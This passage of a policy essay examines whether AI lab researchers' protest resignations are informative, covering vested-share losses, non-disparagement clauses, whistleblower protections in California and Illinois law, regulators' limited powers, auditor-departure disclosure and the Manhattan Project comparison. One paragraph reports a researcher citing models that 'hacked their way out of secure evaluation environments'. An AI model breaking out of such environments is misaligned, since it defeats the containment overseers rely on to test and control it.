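The best-known warnings from AI labs have contained little that outsiders could not have learned elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had made his argument in some form at least four times since 2023. Samuel Marks, one of the colleagues who backed him, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Only an insider could know that, though it is one person's impression.

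Lab staff know things that outsiders would like to know, such as how unreleased models behave in tests and whether a company follows its published safety policy. Someone who resigned and disclosed a fact of this kind would resemble Pollard with his list of valves. Turner came closest when he described what managers had promised staff about military work.

Most AI warnings also concern harm that has not happened yet, and waiting does little to test them. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and an outsider finds the two equally believable. If ten years pass safely, the outsider should still give the 10 percent estimate a probability of about 48 percent (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)) of being the right one. Only a catastrophe would strongly support that estimate.

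Parnas also warned about a system that did not exist, but anyone could examine his reasons. AI researchers can give reasons that others can check by pointing to smaller events that have already happened. Marks, for example, cited models that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" (Nolan). The companies had confirmed those incidents, so people did not have to rely on his word alone.

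### What leaving costs

Much of a lab researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning the employee gains ownership in stages. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so the loss can be large.

However, a rival lab will often make up for the money a researcher loses by resigning. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta disputed. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes researchers moving constantly among a few companies, some of them wanting shares before a stock market listing. In one month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic.

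A researcher who lost $1 million in unvested shares by resigning in protest would end up $500,000 better off if a rival paid $1.5 million to hire them (the numbers are invented). Someone with a sincere objection may still join a lab they think is more careful, as Leike may have done when he went to Anthropic, but outsiders can't treat the move as a sacrifice. They learn more from someone who turns down such offers, as Turner did, or leaves the industry, as Coxon said he was doing (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

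Money may be a poor measure of what people who are already rich give up by resigning. According to Axios, top researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds, and they lose both if they leave the field. Some also expect their skills to lose value as AI automates their work. For them, a few years away could mean missing the best-paid period of their careers.

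### Who is free to speak, and to whom

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also barred departing staff from revealing that they had promised not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make the promise, and the New York Times later reported that the shares he thought he was giving up were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

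That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking labs to drop such terms and to let employees go public when internal complaints fail. In July, Anthropic said it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements but had never tied them to vested shares. It said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

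Former staff can therefore criticize these companies fairly freely, but they still have to protect confidential information, so they can easily say how worried they are but may be unable to explain exactly why. Coxon had this problem with the Anthropic chart that had no numbers on one axis.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets some employees report serious dangers despite confidentiality agreements. As reproduced by FindLaw, it protects reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the danger, but not reports to journalists or the public. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the mistreatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

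The protection has several gaps, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents are protected when they report a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking. That group might include most people who work on safety, but it would probably not include someone like Coxon, who worked on training. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although labs often rely on them for safety testing. Early drafts covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower.

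Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the law leaves employees with a far greater moral responsibility to describe the risks than it places legally on the companies. The other states with similar laws have made different choices:

| | California | Illinois | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower protection in the AI law | Yes | Yes, with a required channel for anonymous internal reports | No, though the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's |
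| Employee can sue under the AI law | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit required | No | Yearly, from 2028 | No |

California's anonymous channel is much like the one in Illinois. This comparison draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

California's section on AI whistleblowers does not mention former employees. It mainly helps people who report while still employed, like the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, does protect former staff, as well as contractors and, in some cases, people who go public after officials have failed to act.

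### Who can act on a warning

The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to approve an airliner, ground it or limit its production. It has grounded the 737 MAX and limited its production. A company that loses its auditor must tell the SEC within days, and a stock exchange can delist the company if it doesn't file its accounts.

Nobody in the United States has comparable powers over AI models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI found that the office had no clear power to make a company change anything. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law, and no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. An employee could therefore make a well-founded report to the right official, who might be unable to act on it.

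The fines are also small. An earlier version of the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of their revenue for a year. The European Union comes closest to an aviation-style regulator, because the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market.

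Anthropic's stock market listing in November did give it one powerful regulator. Nolan noted before the listing that AI companies going public would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. If Anthropic misled investors about safety, the SEC could act, and federal law protects and sometimes pays people who report such conduct to it. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so a company that tells them frankly that its product could be catastrophic may have done all that securities law requires.

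A regulator with strong powers would not be enough by itself. The FAA had such powers before the 737 MAX crashes, but the Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf who had doubts about MCAS did not report them to the agency. Warnings from AI labs, by contrast, reach the public within hours but seldom reach anyone who can order a lab to stop.

### Can the labs manage without them?

AI is taking over some of the work that a researcher could once withhold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated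 "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

The companies report these figures themselves and have an interest in making them impressive. Even if the figures are accurate, it isn't obvious that AI makes researchers easier to replace. Suppose AI raises a researcher's output from one unit of work a year to four. If that researcher resigns, the lab now loses four units a year instead of one, or almost nothing if a colleague can also direct the researcher's AI systems. Researchers whose colleagues could easily take over therefore have less leverage than before, while someone who is the only person to understand part of a training run may have more.

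Labs pay so much to hire some people that they evidently consider them very hard to replace. Axios adds that research depends on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects. But a departure disrupts only the lab that loses the researcher, and if the researcher joins a rival, the industry keeps the skill. A company mainly concerned with releasing products can also do without a safety researcher more easily than someone who makes models more capable. OpenAI broke up Leike's team after he left.

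A large group would be much harder to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. The staff wanted their chief executive back and were not protesting about safety, and the job offers made the threat easy to carry out. But the episode shows that a lab's staff can force a decision if nearly all of them agree. The more than 1,000 people who signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development did not threaten to leave.

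### Could a lab have to report that its auditor left?

AI companies will soon have outside auditors too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire one every year from 2028 to check whether it follows the law and its own safety framework. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

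The Illinois act's audit provisions do not cover what happens if an auditor resigns halfway through. The company could hire another, and the public might see only the second auditor's report. American securities law had a similar gap until the 1970s. The Illinois act also lets companies require auditors to keep information confidential to protect trade secrets and security, so an auditor that left in alarm might be closer to the position of OPM's lawyers than to that of Ernst & Young.

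The public might eventually learn of a safety lead's departure, because the auditor has to assess how the company empowers the senior staff responsible for its safety controls. But they might learn of it a year late and without the reasons.

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029. They give their reports to the company they audit, and must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor with an obstructive client could use the report to record the obstruction, but only by completing the audit. Auditors don't have to list their clients in the registry, so outsiders couldn't tell from it when an auditor stopped working for one.

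The second law sets up a system for designating expert organizations to assess AI risks but explicitly does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, describes it as voluntary. Neither law requires anyone to report that an auditor or a safety lead has left, and no published proposal seems to either.

A rule for AI labs could borrow from one that already applies to listed companies. When a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement in a Form 8-K filing, give the director a copy, and publish any letter the director sends in reply. Anthropic now has to do this when a director resigns over such a disagreement, but not when its head of safety does.

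An AI version might give a lab four business days to tell a regulator that its auditor or safety lead had left, and would let that person dispute the lab's account. The lab would publish the fact of the departure, while confidential details would go only to the regulator. People could object to this on several grounds:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that nobody has yet agreed on audit methods or on who is qualified (Tech Jacks Solutions). Early auditors might resign simply because they could not do the work.
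- Safety staff change jobs often, so a bare notice would be weak evidence of a problem.
- A description of an unsolved security problem could help attackers.
- A company could pay for a bland explanation, or avoid naming a safety lead at all.
- Managers might confide less in a safety lead whose departure could become a public event.

The rule could address the first three by requiring a stated reason and sending sensitive details to the regulator. Bland explanations are harder to prevent, as Britain's experience with auditors' statements suggests. The worry about candor is more serious for a safety lead than for an auditor, because the Illinois law requires a company to show its auditor what the auditor needs, but nothing requires managers to invite a safety lead to meetings. It might be sensible to start with auditors and see whether the notices are informative.

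### Is it like the Manhattan Project?

People who want AI researchers to think about leaving often compare AI to the atomic bomb. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) begins with the 1939 letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did. An AI researcher writing in Scientific American is "determined that we not repeat the nuclear weapons story". The essay also repeats the doubtful claim that only Rotblat left after the German threat had ended.

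Others think AI is the wrong kind of technology to compare with the bomb. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually and stayed under human control. If they are right, a researcher who stays at a lab is more like an electrical engineer than a bomb designer. Even people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe can accept that it differs from the bomb, which did harm when it worked as its designers intended. The harm that Coxon and Hubinger fear would come from AI systems doing what nobody intended. So it takes much more argument to show that helping to build AI is seriously wrong than it did for a weapon.

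The comparison works better for the reasons people give for taking part. The physicists feared a German bomb, and Coxon described a similar fear at Anthropic of a less careful rival. But Rotblat's reason depended on a single enemy, and he asked to leave in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Labs have several rivals in more than one country, and no intelligence report is likely to show that all of them have stopped. A researcher who joined a lab for this reason might therefore never learn that it no longer holds.

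De Silva could order Rotblat to keep quiet, and Rotblat had no rival American bomb project to join. An AI researcher can post a resignation letter to millions of people and start at a competitor the next month, so resigning brings more publicity than it brought Rotblat but may be weaker evidence of conviction.

Neither Rotblat's departure nor the Chicago scientists' objections stopped the bomb, so even a close parallel would not settle whether to resign. The most useful thing for a lab researcher to copy from Rotblat may be the condition he set for himself. A researcher who works on AI because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first could write down now what evidence would show that this was no longer true, or that their own lab was no longer the more careful one.
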